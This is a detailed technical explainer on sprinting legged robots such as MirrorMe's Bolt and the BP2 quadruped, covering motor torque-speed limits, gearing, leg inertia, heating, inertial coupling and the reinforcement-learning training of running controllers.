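Two-legged running is harder to balance sideways, because at most one foot is on the ground at a time. To keep the body from tipping, the ground force has to pass close to the centre of mass, perhaps 10 cm to the inside of the hip joint. With 1,490 newtons acting at that distance, the motor that controls sideways tilt at the hip would have to hold about 150 newton-metres on average during every contact. This torque is more than the 120 newton-metre peak of BP2's motors, and it doesn't help move the robot forward.

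## Motors, joints and feet

A motor can deliver its peak torque only at low speed, so a joint that is strong enough for standing or walking may be too weak for a sprint. In the motors most running robots use, current in fixed coils pushes a rotor fitted with magnets. The moving magnets induce a voltage in the coils, called back-EMF, that opposes the supply. Back-EMF grows with speed, leaving less of the supply voltage to drive the current that produces torque.

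Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, wrote this limit for Hound, a 45 kg four-legged robot from the Korean university KAIST. For a motor that is speeding up a joint, it is

$$\frac{R}{K_t}\,\tau + \frac{1}{K_v}\,\omega \le V_{bus}$$

where $\tau$ is torque, $\omega$ is the motor's speed, $V_{bus}$ is the supply voltage and $R$ is the resistance of the coils. $K_t$ is the torque per unit of current and $K_v$ is the speed per volt. The available torque falls in a straight line as speed rises, and reaches zero at the unloaded speed. At low speeds a separate cap applies, because very large currents overheat the coils and produce less and less extra torque.

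A motor can produce more torque when braking a joint than when driving it at the same speed, because the back-EMF then helps to produce the current. This is useful just after takeoff, when the hip has to stop a leg that is still swinging backwards.

The straight line overstates the torque available at high speed. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the BP2 team, also accounts for the voltage that the motor's current induces as the rotor turns. This extra voltage and the voltage that drives the torque combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the supply limits the long side. BP2 runs on 60 volts, which gives a limit of about 33 volts in the paper's equations. If the extra voltage reaches 15 volts, only 29 remain for overcoming the back-EMF and producing torque.

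### Gearing for 10 metres per second

A gearbox with ratio $G$ multiplies the motor's torque by $G$ and divides its speed by $G$, ignoring friction. BP2's ratio is 8.5, and its joints reach 120 newton-metres and 21.4 radians per second (a radian is about 57 degrees). Its motors therefore produce about 14 newton-metres and turn at up to 182 radians per second, or 1,700 revolutions per minute. *Mastering Agile Jumping Skills from Simple Practices with Iterative Learning Control* (2024) notes that no ratio gives a joint its highest torque and its highest speed at once.

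At 10 metres per second, Bolt's 0.9-metre leg has to sweep backwards at

$$\omega = \frac{v}{L} = \frac{10}{0.9} \approx 11 \text{ radians per second}$$

The rate rises from about 9.6 radians per second at touchdown, when the leg is stretched out, to 12.8 in the middle of stance, when the leg is 12 cm shorter.

Bolt's motors are unpublished, but the 1.8-metre humanoid in *Push the Limit*, built by the Chinese company Noetix Robotics, is a useful comparison. Its leg motors have a peak torque of 330 newton-metres and an unloaded speed of 19.15 radians per second. Bolt's estimated sweep is 58% of that speed. The table shows how much torque such a joint would have left with different gearing, if torque fell in a straight line from its peak at standstill:

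| Gear ratio, relative to Noetix's | Torque at standstill | Unloaded speed | Torque left at 11.1 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 495 Nm | 12.8 rad/s | 65 Nm |
| Unchanged | 330 Nm | 19.2 rad/s | 139 Nm |
| Two-thirds | 220 Nm | 28.7 rad/s | 135 Nm |
| Half | 165 Nm | 38.3 rad/s | 117 Nm |

The torques in the last column are probably too low, because most motors hold their peak torque over a range of low speeds before it declines. But the table still shows that changing the gear ratio would help little. Too high a ratio leaves the joint with little or no torque at high speed, and lowering it from Noetix's value gains nothing, because the motor's power is the constraint. More torque at 11 radians per second requires a more powerful motor or a higher supply voltage, which raises the unloaded speed in proportion. Tao, Cheng and colleagues also suggest flux weakening, which uses some of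 the current to partly cancel the magnets' field. This reduces the back-EMF and lets the motor turn faster, but it requires extra current.

Noetix's robot approached its torque limits well before its motor speed limits. At its average speed of 7.14 metres per second, its legs would sweep at only about 7.5 radians per second, assuming human proportions. At the highest speed tested on the physical robot, its hip and knee joints reached about 99% of their torque limits, and its ankles about 90%. To run at 10 metres per second, Bolt probably needs stronger motors than Noetix's robot has, or a gait that needs less torque.

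The sweep rate is only a rough guide to how fast the hip motor turns, because the knee moves the foot too. BP2 stands 55 cm tall, so at 13.2 metres per second its legs would have to sweep at 24 radians per second or more, faster than its motors can turn. Its knees presumably add the rest of the foot's speed.

### The cost of a heavy foot

Swinging the leg forward may be harder on the hip than pushing it back. At 5.5 steps a second, Bolt's leg must reverse direction twice within its 0.27-second swing. If its speed rises and falls smoothly, the leg must reach about 12 radians per second forwards and accelerate at up to 240 radians per second squared.

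The torque needed to swing the leg depends on the leg's moment of inertia, to which each bit of mass contributes in proportion to the square of its distance from the hip. One kilogram adds about 10 newton-metres to the peak torque if placed 20 cm below the hip, and about 190 if placed at the end of a straight 0.9-metre leg. Folding the knee reduces the torque by bringing the foot closer to the hip, but a leg that has just pushed off is still nearly straight.

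Designers therefore keep heavy parts high in the leg. Shin and colleagues replaced Hound's cylindrical foot with a section of a sphere just large enough for the angles at which the foot meets and leaves the ground. This cut the lower leg's mass to 38% of the original and its inertia to 37%. Even so, swinging a leg fast can need more torque than its motor can produce. In the optimised BP2 gait that Tao and colleagues calculated for 10 metres per second, reversing the thigh's motion takes about 250 newton-metres, more than twice the motor's peak torque. Inertial coupling with the rest of the body provides part of the difference.

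If the ground force of 1,490 newtons estimated earlier passes 15 cm from the knee, the joint has to resist a torque of about 220 newton-metres on average, and perhaps 350 at the peak. The peak comes when the knee is most bent and hardly turning, so the motor's maximum torque matters more there than its speed.

### What is known of Bolt's joints and feet

MirrorMe gave no figures for Bolt's redesigned joints and high-power drive. According to Mugglehead, the company said the robot's top speed comes more from cadence than stride length, which fits the launch video. A robot that relies on cadence needs hips that can reverse a leg quickly, so it is plausible that MirrorMe focused on the joints. BP2's motors would not have been enough, because Bolt weighs about twice as much and has much longer legs.

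Bolt also has flexible soles and enclosed motors. Enclosing a motor keeps out dust and water but can trap heat unless the casing conducts it away.

A bending sole lets the front of the foot stay flat while the heel rises. A stiff sole would tip onto its front edge, leaving less area for grip. The bend could also keep the foot on the ground slightly longer, which would reduce the force needed. It is uncertain whether these benefits matter at 10 metres per second, because most research on robot feet covers slower movement.

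The most direct test is a simulation by Kim, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study on Agility, Efficiency, and Impact Absorption of Bipedal Robots*. They trained a 32 kg two-legged robot in the same way with and without powered toes:

| Measure | With toes | Without toes |
|---|---|---|
| Power when walking at 1.33 m/s | 260 W | 313 W |
| Heel-strike force when walking | 970 N | 1,021 N |
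| Average distance from the set path on an agility course | 0.23 m | 0.31 m |
| Time to complete the course | 16.06 s | 16.08 s |
| Highest speed on the course | 3.31 m/s | 3.55 m/s |

The toes saved energy, softened landings slightly and made turns more accurate, but the robot without them reached a higher speed. That speed difference isn't strong evidence against a flexible sole for sprinting, because the course included sharp turns and neither version was being tested for top speed. Bolt's sole may also bend passively, which would avoid the weight and complexity of a toe motor but leave the controller unable to control the push directly.

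The evidence for springy parts is stronger elsewhere in the leg. In the simulations of *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Exploits Passive Body Dynamics for High-Performance Biped Robot Locomotion* (2026), a two-legged robot that exploited passive body dynamics used 16.5 kilojoules in running, while a version driven only by joint torques used 154.9. The comparison covers the whole body, so it doesn't show that the feet produced the saving. For walking, *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) found that a humanoid matched people well at the hip and knee but less well at the ankle. Human tendons store and return energy at the ankle, while a rigidly driven robot has to produce the same push with its motors and time it correctly.

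BP2 has two parallel springs in each leg, with a combined stiffness of 6,000 newtons per metre. Its cleated feet are modelled on cheetah paws and sprinting shoes. The cleats cover an arc of more than 60 degrees, so some of them grip at any likely landing angle. A bending sole might help Bolt grip in a similar way.

### Heat and endurance

A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat produced in its coils is proportional to the square of the current. A joint working at twice the torque therefore heats about four times as fast. A motor can briefly exceed its sustainable output because its metal takes time to warm up.

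During BP2's 86-second endurance run on the treadmill, the most heavily loaded joint, a rear hip, warmed almost steadily at about 1.8 °C per second, or roughly 155 °C over the whole run. The steady rise suggests that the joint retained most of the heat.

Heat weakens a motor's magnets, so the motor needs more current to produce the same torque. It also raises the resistance of the copper coils. If the coils warmed by the full 155 °C, their resistance would rise by about 60%, and so would the heat produced by a given current. Tao and colleagues found that the motor's cycle of torque and speed expanded during the run, towards the limit of what the motor could deliver.

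A joint's torque margin is the difference between the most torque it can supply and the torque it is using. The controller needs this margin to correct errors. If overheating uses up the margin, the robot can no longer push on the ground as balance requires, and it can fall well before anything burns out. Running close to its limits also reduces a robot's margin, even without overheating. In simulation, Noetix's robot recovered from every test push at 5.5 metres per second, but at 6.5 it recovered from only 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways ones.

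A 100-metre sprint of about 13 seconds would add only 23 °C at BP2's rate of heating. Heat is more likely to limit Bolt in repeated sprints with short rests. No comparable heating test of Bolt appears to be public, and Bolt's larger motors and enclosures could make its rate quite different.

### Whether hardware is now the limit

Jin Yongbin argues that hardware now limits robots more than algorithms do. He also puts the power density of muscle at about 300 watts per kilogram and that of motors at 3,000 or more. These claims seem to conflict, because a tenfold advantage in power density should make hardware less of a limit than algorithms.

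Part of the explanation is what the motor figure includes. *Ethorobotic rats for rodent behavioral research* gives about 200 watts per kilogram for mammalian muscle and 700 for good hobby servos, and puts high-performance brushless motors well above that. *The biohybrid autonomous robots (BAR)* gives only 170 to 500 for electric actuators, and 40 to 225 for muscle, with peaks of 1,000. Jin's figure for muscle is therefore reasonable, but his figure for motors is plausible only for the short-term peak of a bare motor. A joint also needs a gearbox, bearings, a housing and electronics, and the robot must carry a battery. *Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020) notes that muscle does the work of battery, electronics and actuator together.

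Even a fair figure for power density is not enough to predict how fast a robot can run. Power is torque multiplied by speed, and a motor may reach its maximum power at a combination of the two that the leg never uses. The knee, for example, needs its greatest torque when it is barely moving and delivering almost no power. The first joint to reach its limit also limits the whole robot, even if the others have power to spare. Shin and colleagues found that one overloaded motor limited Hound until they rewarded a gait that shared the load among all four legs.

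*Why can animals outrun robots?* (Burden et al., 2024) compares animals and machines in power supply, frame, actuation, sensing and control. It finds that the engineered parts are mostly as good as the biological ones or better, and concludes that animals run better because their parts work better together. The comparison concerns agility, range and robustness, so it doesn't directly explain straight-line speed, but it suggests that stronger motors alone won't make robots run as well as animals.

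The best support for Jin's view comes from Noetix's robot, whose joints were at their torque limits. Relaxing those limits in simulation made the robot faster, so hardware was clearly the constraint for that robot with that controller.

BP2 provides the best evidence on the other side. Tao, Cheng and colleagues compared several ways of training a controller for the same simulated robot. The simplest version reached 9.4 metres per second and the full method 12.4, a gain of 32% without any change to the motors. Part of this came from teaching the controller what the motors could really do, since the full method without its torque-speed limits reached only 11.0. On the physical robot, the full method produced an outdoor peak of 11.65 metres per second and a 100-metre time of 11.67 seconds, better than the 10.74 and 12.2 in the team's other paper. (BP2's treadmill peak is then only 13% above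 its outdoor one, and the same proportion would put Bolt at about 8.8 metres per second outdoors instead of 8.1.)

Jin is probably right that motors limit the speed of the fastest robots. His claim that they matter more than algorithms is harder to accept, because his own team made BP2 almost a third faster by changing only the software. Tao, Cheng and colleagues also write that their controllers still rely too heavily on the hips, so spreading the load more evenly may get more speed from the same motors.

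## How the team designs robots for speed

A robot can run faster if its motors are stronger or if its gait requires less torque. The Bolt team's published design research concentrates on the gait. The fullest account is the September 2026 paper on BP2, in which Tao and colleagues argue that the weight of a swinging leg, which engineers usually treat as a burden, can do part of the motors' work.

When a limb speeds up or slows down, it pushes on the body it is attached to. The body moves a little, which changes the torque the other limbs need. The team calls this effect inertial coupling. It is small in slow walking but grows quickly with speed.

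### Why engineers usually make legs light

Most designers put the heavy motors close to the body because a light leg takes less torque to swing and hits the ground less hard. In *Tello Leg* (2022), Sim and Ramos call this proximal actuation and propose a measure of how motor placement affects a robot's overall dynamics. Using that measure, they found that the best agile robots already follow this rule. The humanoid leg in *Design and Analysis of a Nonlinear Parallel Mechanism Coupling* (2026) is a recent example. Its thigh weighs 4.07 kg, or 80% of the leg's mass, while its shank weighs 0.70 kg and its ankle and foot together weigh 0.30 kg.

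According to Tao and colleagues, the rule is also popular because a controller trained in simulation is more likely to work on a real robot with light legs. Simulators model impacts poorly, and heavy legs make the errors larger.

But a light leg may not be strong enough. A slender shin bends more under load, and BP2's shins kept breaking at 6 metres per second until the team made new ones from carbon fibre, according to the Hangzhou government. Stronger motors also weigh more. Tao and colleagues point out that cheetahs and greyhounds run very fast on legs that make up a large share of their body mass. This is only weak evidence that heavy legs help, because animals need leg muscle to run, and a cheetah with equally strong but lighter legs might be faster.

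### Two pendulums on a sliding beam

In 1665 the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam settled into a common rhythm. Tao and colleagues use a simplified version of his set-up to explain coupling. Two pendulums, each with a mass $m$ at the end of a rod of length $l$, hang from a beam of mass $M$ that can slide sideways. The mass ratio

$$R = \frac{M}{m}$$

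determines how strongly the pendulums affect each other. If $R$ is large, the beam hardly moves and each pendulum swings almost independently. If $R$ is small, the beam moves a lot and carries energy between them. In one simulation without motors, the researchers released one pendulum from 60 degrees and left the other at rest. After about six swings, the two had the same energy on average.

They then added a motor at each pivot. The torque that pendulum $i$ needs, as a multiple of $mgl$, is

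$$u_i = \underbrace{\theta_i'' + \sin\theta_i}_{\text{beam fixed}} + \underbrace{\frac{\cos\theta_i}{R+2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\left(\sin\theta_j\,\theta_j'^2 - \cos\theta_j\,\theta_j''\right)}_{\text{coupling}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from vertical and each prime is a rate of change, with time in units of $\sqrt{l/g}$. The term $\theta_i''$ is the torque needed to accelerate the pendulum, and $\sin\theta_i$ is the torque needed to hold it up against gravity.

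The coupling term is the sideways acceleration of the beam multiplied by $\cos\theta_i$. Inside the sum, $\sin\theta_j\,\theta_j'^2$ is the sideways pull of a weight moving in a circle, and $-\cos\theta_j\,\theta_j''$ is the backward push on the beam when a pendulum accelerates forwards. Dividing by $R+2$, the total mass in units of $m$, converts these forces into an acceleration.

Suppose that the beam weighs as much as one pendulum, so $R = 1$, and that the swings are small. The cosines are then close to 1, and the term with $\theta_j'^2$ is negligible. If the pendulums swing together, both have the same angle $\theta$, and the equation becomes

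$$u = \theta'' + \theta - \tfrac{2}{3}\theta'' = \tfrac{1}{3}\theta'' + \theta$$

The inertial torque, the part that accelerates the pendulum, falls to a third of its fixed-beam value because the beam recoils. For every 3 cm the weights swing forwards relative to the beam, the beam slides 2 cm backwards, so the weights move only 1 cm relative to the room. The gravity torque doesn't change, but it is much smaller than the inertial torque when the pendulum swings fast.

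If the pendulums swing in exactly opposite directions, one pushes the beam left as hard as the other pushes it right. The beam stays still, the coupling term is zero, and each motor has to supply the full torque. This is true for large swings as well as small ones. (Huygens's own clocks settled into this opposed rhythm.)

For small swings that are out of step by a phase angle $\varphi$, the remaining fraction of the inertial torque is

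$$\frac{\sqrt{(R+1)^2 - 2(R+1)\cos\varphi + 1}}{R+2}$$

| Pendulums out of step by | Inertial torque, $R = 1$ | Inertial torque, $R = 4.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (together) | 33% | 69% |
| An eighth of a cycle | 49% | 74% |
| A quarter of a cycle | 75% | 86% |
| Half a cycle (opposite) | 100% | 100% |

In their own example, Tao and colleagues use $R = 1$ and pendulums an eighth of a cycle apart. Their pendulums swing 57 degrees to each side, too far for the small-swing formula to be accurate, but they also found a large drop in peak torque.

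In the team's model of BP2, each of the four legs weighs 2.8 kg, which leaves 24.8 kg for the trunk. BP2 trots, moving diagonally opposite legs together in pairs that weigh 5.6 kg each, so the trunk weighs about 4.4 times as much as each pair. At this ratio, even perfectly matched swings would save less than a third of the inertial torque.

The pendulum model also doesn't show that a heavy leg needs less torque than a light one. In ordinary units, the inertial torque for two pendulums swinging together is

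$$\tau = ml^2\ddot\theta \times \frac{M}{M+2m}$$

For a given beam, this still rises with $m$, though coupling makes extra leg weight easier to swing than one would expect.

### From pendulums to a running robot

Tao and colleagues next modelled BP2 from the side. The trunk can move forwards, move up and down, and pitch. It has one front and one rear limb, each with a hip and a knee, and each limb stands for one diagonal pair of legs. The equation of motion is

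$$\mathbf{M}\ddot{\mathbf{q}} = \boldsymbol{\tau}_a + \mathbf{J}^T\mathbf{F} + \boldsymbol{\tau}_p - \mathbf{C} - \mathbf{G}$$

Here $\mathbf{q}$ lists the trunk position and the joint angles, and $\mathbf{M}$ is the mass matrix, which relates accelerations to forces. The right side contains the motor torques $\boldsymbol{\tau}_a$; the ground force $\mathbf{F}$, which $\mathbf{J}^T$ converts into joint torques; and the torques $\boldsymbol{\tau}_p$ from passive parts such as springs. The last two terms are $\mathbf{C}$, which contains speed-dependent effects such as centrifugal force, and gravity, $\mathbf{G}$.

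The inertial part of the equation for a hip, which is joint $i$, is

$$M_{ii}\ddot q_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\ddot q_j$$

The first term is the torque needed to accelerate the leg about its own hip. The sum is the coupling torque, which comes from everything else that is accelerating.

At 10 metres per second, the load on the hip peaks about a fifth of the way through the cycle, when the thigh switches from swinging backwards to swinging forwards. The first term then reaches about 250 newton-metres, or 2.1 times the motor's peak torque. (Tao and colleagues write 2.5 times, which doesn't match the peak of 120 newton-metres in their table.) Coupling acts in the same direction as the motor at that moment and supplies the rest of the torque.

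While the foot is on the ground, coupling contributes even more, providing most of the torque that balances the leg's inertia. As the calculated running speed rises from 0 to 10 metres per second, the hip motor produces more torque, but its share of all the torques at the joint falls and coupling's share grows.

Limb motion also affects the ground force. Three-quarters of the way through the cycle, the vertical force from the speed-dependent effects in $\mathbf{C}$ alone reaches 1.19 times the robot's weight. These effects increase with limb mass. They can shift the time at which the foot pushes hardest, but they cannot change the average push over a full cycle.

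The two limbs in this model are half a cycle apart, and pendulums in that arrangement save nothing. Tao and colleagues write that the pendulum model isn't meant to represent the whole robot, but they don't explain this mismatch. It probably arises because running legs are never mirror images of each other. One is fairly straight while the other folds, one may be on the ground while the other is in the air, and the trunk bounces and pitches as well as sliding.

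The coupling sum for a hip also includes the knee of the same leg. When the knee folds quickly, the shank pushes back on the thigh. Some of what Tao and colleagues describe as coupling between limbs may therefore be coupling within a single limb, and they don't give separate figures for the two. The same kind of effect occurs in human sprinters. According to *Joint Torque and Mechanical Power of Lower Extremity*, torques caused by the leg's own motion increase when the joints bend and straighten rapidly during the swing.

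These torques come from a calculated gait, not from measurements on the robot. Tao and colleagues trained BP2's controller without using the calculated gait as a guide, so the real robot may benefit from coupling more or less than the model does. The best test would be to run the same robot with heavier and lighter legs, but the team has not reported such a test.

### Choosing the gait and the hardware together

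Tao and colleagues let a computer search for a robot's hardware and gait at the same time. An engineer who chooses the hardware first and then looks for the best gait it allows risks missing slightly different hardware that would have allowed a much better gait.

They began with the gait alone. They divided one cycle into four segments, each with a fixed number of points in time. At every point, the program chose the joint angles, joint speeds, motor torques and ground forces, and it could also make each segment longer or shorter. Engineers call this method direct collocation. The program can change the whole cycle at once, without simulating the run from beginning to end each time, as long as the result satisfies a set of conditions:

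- The motion from each point to the next obeys the equation of motion.
- A foot on the ground doesn't slip or pull on the ground, and a foot in the air stays above it.
- The cycle ends in the same posture and at the same speeds as it began.
- The robot covers enough ground to match the target speed.
- Each motor stays within the torque available at its current speed.

Among the gaits that met these conditions, the program looked for one with low mechanical power, low torques and ground forces, and few sudden changes. The score didn't reward coupling, but coupling appeared in the result anyway, which is good evidence that it reduces the load on the motors, at least in the model. However, the researchers fixed the order of the footfalls in advance, so the program couldn't find a completely different gait, such as a gallop.

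They then kept the motors the same and let the program change three hardware values as well:

| Hardware value | Result | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Gear ratio | 8.5 | A higher ratio gives the joint more torque but a lower top speed |
| Leg length | 0.35 m | A longer leg sweeps more slowly at a given running speed but is harder to swing |
| Spring stiffness | 6,000 N/m | A softer spring stores more energy under a given force but lets the leg shorten more |

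The 0.35-metre length matches that of the thigh alone in the team's list of model dimensions. With a stiffness of 6,000 newtons per metre, the springs compress by 5 cm under a force of 300 newtons and store 7.5 joules.

The search found suitable gearing, leg length and springs for BP2's motors, but it didn't vary leg mass. It therefore tested the effect of heavier legs only indirectly, because leg length and gearing also affect inertia. Gearing multiplies the inertia of a motor's spinning part, as measured at the joint, by the square of the gear ratio, which is about 72 for a ratio of 8.5.

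Tao and colleagues don't report how much speed each of the three values contributed, or how a robot with more conventional values would have performed. The measured motor data do support the choice of gearing, because in fast running the rear hips and front knees used the full range of torque and speed available to them.

### How BP2 is built

BP2 is 80 cm long, 44 cm wide and 55 cm tall, and weighs 36 kg with its battery. The team set the centre of mass low, which helps the robot hold a straight course. The front feet are further apart than the rear ones so the legs don't hit each other when they overlap in a long stride.

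The gearboxes have a low ratio, so a push on the foot can turn the motor backwards. This lets the motor absorb part of the impact of each landing that the teeth of a stiffer gearbox would have to absorb. The frame and the main parts of the legs are made of aluminium and titanium alloys. A small board with an Intel Atom processor, a type designed for cheap tablets, does all the onboard computing.

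The Hangzhou government described a somewhat different machine in January 2025. It weighed 38 kg, stood 63 cm tall, took up to five strides a second and had the carbon-fibre shins. The team may have rebuilt the robot in the 20 months between the two accounts, or the accounts may rely on different ways of measuring it.

The team kept most of the weight high in BP2's legs, even though it argues that engineers should stop treating limb inertia purely as a burden. In its model, the thigh has 2.2 kg of the leg's 2.8 kg, or 79%, almost the same share as in the conventional humanoid leg described above, and the thigh's centre of mass is only 2.4 cm from the hip.

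### Speed for a given motor

To compare BP2 with other robots, Tao and colleagues divide a robot's weight times its speed by the peak torque times the top speed of one of its motors:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{mgv}{\tau_{max}\,\omega_{max}}$$

The result has no units. For BP2 it is

$$\frac{36 \times 9.8 \times 10.74}{120 \times 21.4} = \frac{3{,}789}{2{,}568} \approx 1.475$$

which agrees with the published value. The table applies the same formula to some of the other robots in the team's list:

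| Robot | Mass | Top speed | Torque × speed of one motor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP2 | 36 kg | 10.74 m/s | 2,568 W | 1.48 |
| KAIST Raibo2 | 44.5 kg | 5.8 m/s | 2,050 W | 1.23 |
| Unitree Go2 | 15 kg | 5 m/s | 711 W | 1.03 |
| Unitree B2 | 60 kg | 6 m/s | 4,600 W | 0.77 |
| KAIST Hound | 45 kg | 6.5 m/s | 4,263 W | 0.67 |
| First Black Panther | 10 kg | 5 m/s | 756 W | 0.65 |
| MIT Cheetah III | 45 kg | 3 m/s | 4,830 W | 0.27 |

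In the data from Tao and colleagues, the 26 other robots with motor figures have ratios from 0.15 to 1.23, with a median of about 0.65. Fewer than half fall between 0.6 and 0.8, the range the researchers describe as typical of existing robots. BP2 has the highest ratio in the list, more than twice that of the team's first Black Panther. Raibo2, in second place, was built for efficiency and has run a full marathon.

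The ratio can exceed 1 without BP2 getting more power out than it puts in, because neither half of the fraction measures the robot's actual power. The upper half, weight times speed, is the power needed to lift the robot straight up at its running speed, and running on level ground takes much less. The lower half counts only one motor, and no motor can deliver its peak torque at its top speed.

This second problem affects the comparison with Hound, the fastest electric four-legged robot before BP2. Hound's motors are geared for high speeds that it never uses, which inflates the denominator of its ratio. The two robots' motors actually produced almost the same peak power, 1,765 watts for BP2 and about 1,706 for Hound. Using these figures instead of torque times speed shrinks BP2's advantage from 119% to 28%. That is still a real improvement, but most of the difference in the published ratio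 comes from BP2's better-matched gearing, not from coupling.

Software also affects the ratio. In its other 2026 paper, the team reported an outdoor peak of 11.65 metres per second for BP2, which would raise its ratio to 1.60 with the same motors. A company may also quote a cautious top speed for a robot it sells, which would lower that robot's ratio.

Nobody can calculate Bolt's ratio without its motor figures, but other robots' ratios can be used to estimate the motors it would need. Bolt's weight times its claimed speed is 7,350 watts. Noetix's large humanoid has a ratio of about 0.66 if its average speed over 100 metres is used as its peak speed. At that ratio, the torque times speed of Bolt's motors would need to be about 11,000 watts. At BP2's ratio, it would need to be only 5,000 watts, less than the 6,300 watts of Noetix's motors. These estimates are rough because the formula doesn't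 account for how many legs share the work.

### Whether the team designed Bolt this way

The team probably used the same method on Bolt. At an investors' event in Beijing in July 2026, Wang said that MirrorMe's software was the first to optimise a robot's trajectory, control and main design parameters at the same time, and that it could halve development time. The report in the *Economic Information Daily* (2026), a Chinese business newspaper, presented Bolt as a product of this approach and said that it could run 400 metres at 10 metres per second without active cooling. The report gives no measurements and doesn't mention whether the run was on a treadmill, and a pitch to investors isn't strong evidence.

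In August, *到场WRC2026｜镜识科技* (2026), from the financial news site 金融界, also named the design software alongside Bolt and BP2, but didn't explain what it contributed to either. In its launch statement, HIC-ZJU credits high-power drives, an approach that Tao and colleagues say isn't enough by itself, and doesn't mention coupling.

Wang's description also goes further than the paper. Tao and colleagues optimised the gait and trained the controller in separate stages, which they list as a limitation. Wang may have used "control" to mean only the motor torques, which the program does choose together with the gait. Or the software may have improved since the team designed BP2.

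The method should work for a humanoid, and may be more useful there. *Humanoid Robot Co-Design* (2023) notes that many earlier design methods treat the limbs as massless. That is acceptable for most four-legged robots, but humanoids often need heavier legs because two legs have to carry the whole weight. BP2's model includes the mass of every part of the leg. The three hardware values would have to change because Bolt is larger.

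### Two legs, a twisting trunk and the arms

The benefit of coupling may be quite different in a robot with two legs. Bolt's legs swing in opposite directions, so their forward and backward pushes on the trunk largely cancel. But because the hips are side by side, these pushes also twist the trunk about its vertical axis. As the left leg swings forwards, it pushes the left hip back, while the right leg swings backwards and pushes the right hip forwards.

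This twist could save torque as the sliding beam does, because each hip moves in the opposite direction to its leg. A rough estimate from the pendulum equations assumes that Bolt has human proportions, with legs of 12 kg, hips 10 cm from the midline and an upper body with a moment of inertia of 0.7 kg m² about the vertical. If nothing resisted the twist, the hips would need about a quarter less inertial torque, but the trunk would swing about 30 degrees to each side on every stride, making it very hard to place the feet accurately. This is an extrapolation from the pendulum model, and the team has not published it.

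A runner has to hold the trunk fairly still, and in flight it can't push against the ground to do so. In *Realtime Limb Trajectory Optimization for Humanoid Running Through Centroidal Angular Momentum Dynamics*, Sovukluk, Schuller and colleagues (2025) show that a robot in the air can control its orientation only by moving its limbs. Its total angular momentum is fixed from takeoff to landing, so if the legs gain some in one direction, the rest of the body has to gain the same amount in the other. The robot's forward speed doesn't affect this balance, but fast running makes the problem worse because the limbs move faster. If they move badly, the robot lands tilted or spinning, and the next contact may be too short to correct it.

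Swinging the arms helps counter the twist from the legs. With human proportions, each of Bolt's arms would weigh about 3.8 kg and hang 20 cm from the midline. To cancel the twist completely, the arms' centres of mass would have to move 1.6 times as fast as those of the legs, which is difficult for a shorter limb. People use more of the body to balance the twist. *Running towards injury* lists the head, arms, trunk, pelvis and legs, together with the twisting force between foot and ground.

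Koo, Ogihara and Koo (2025), in *Active Arm Swing During Running Improves Rotational Stability of the Upper Body*, simulated a human runner with 150 muscles at a little over 3 metres per second. The upper body twisted through 30.5 degrees relative to the pelvis with normal arm swing, 51.1 degrees with the arms folded and fixed to the chest, and 75.0 degrees with the arms hanging loose. Loose arms were worse than fixed ones, so the arms have to move at the right time, and their mass alone isn't enough. Active arm swing also used about 5% less total energy than fixed arms, because it reduced the energy used by the legs and torso by more than the arms needed to move. The model is based on one recreational runner at about a third of Bolt's speed.

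Robots also seem to benefit from moving their arms. In *Achieving Stable High-Speed Locomotion for Humanoid Robots with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) write that humanoids often fall at high speed because the swinging leg twists the body. When they rewarded a simulated humanoid for keeping its angular momentum low and let it use its shoulders and elbows, it followed speed commands of up to 3.5 metres per second more accurately. They also changed the rewards for body height, foot clearance and joint angles, so the arms may explain only part of the improvement. *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a similar reward gave a physical robot a natural arm swing when walking and helped it recover better from disturbances.

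All of these studies use inertial coupling to keep the body steady, while Tao and colleagues use it to reduce the load on the motors. The two aims may conflict in a humanoid, because arms that stop the trunk from twisting also stop the twist from reducing the torque the motors must supply. Bolt would still benefit from coupling within each leg and from the trunk's pitching and bouncing.

The BP2 analysis can't show how large these effects are in Bolt. It is two-dimensional and covers only straight-line running, so it leaves out twisting, sideways motion and turning. Tao and colleagues write that they could extend the method to three dimensions. That would be a refinement for a four-legged robot sprinting in a straight line, but a design program for Bolt would need it from the start.

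## How the controller learns to run

HIC-ZJU describes Bolt's controller only as "advanced whole-body control" and has not explained how it works or how the team developed it. But the team has published its method for BP2, and other groups have published methods for humanoids that run at up to about 7 metres per second.

A policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into joint commands, controls each of these robots. The researchers trained the policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Bolt probably has such a policy, since the same team used one for BP2, but nobody has confirmed it.

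Before about 2019, researchers mostly used reinforcement learning for legged robots in simulation. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019) reported an early success in moving a policy from simulation to an advanced machine, the dog-sized, four-legged ANYmal. In *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Margolis, Yang and colleagues got the MIT Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot, to sustain 3.9 metres per second, and also to run and turn fast on grass, ice and gravel.

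### The training loop

Training starts in simulation because an untrained policy falls constantly, and falls at speed wreck robots. A computer can also simulate many robots at once. For *Push the Limit*, eight graphics cards simulated 32,768 copies of Noetix's humanoid in parallel, in 20-second episodes.

Fifty times a second, the policy receives 63 numbers. Seven give the commanded speed and turning rate, and whether the robot should stand, turn on the spot, walk or run. Five describe the tilt and rotation of the body. The rest are the angle and speed of each of the 17 joints and the policy's own previous output. The policy also receives the last ten sets of readings, which cover 0.2 seconds. The readings don't include the robot's forward speed, so the policy has to infer it from the recent motion.

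The policy then outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller converts the target into torque. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GaitSpan*, write this step as

$$\tau = K_p(\hat q - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

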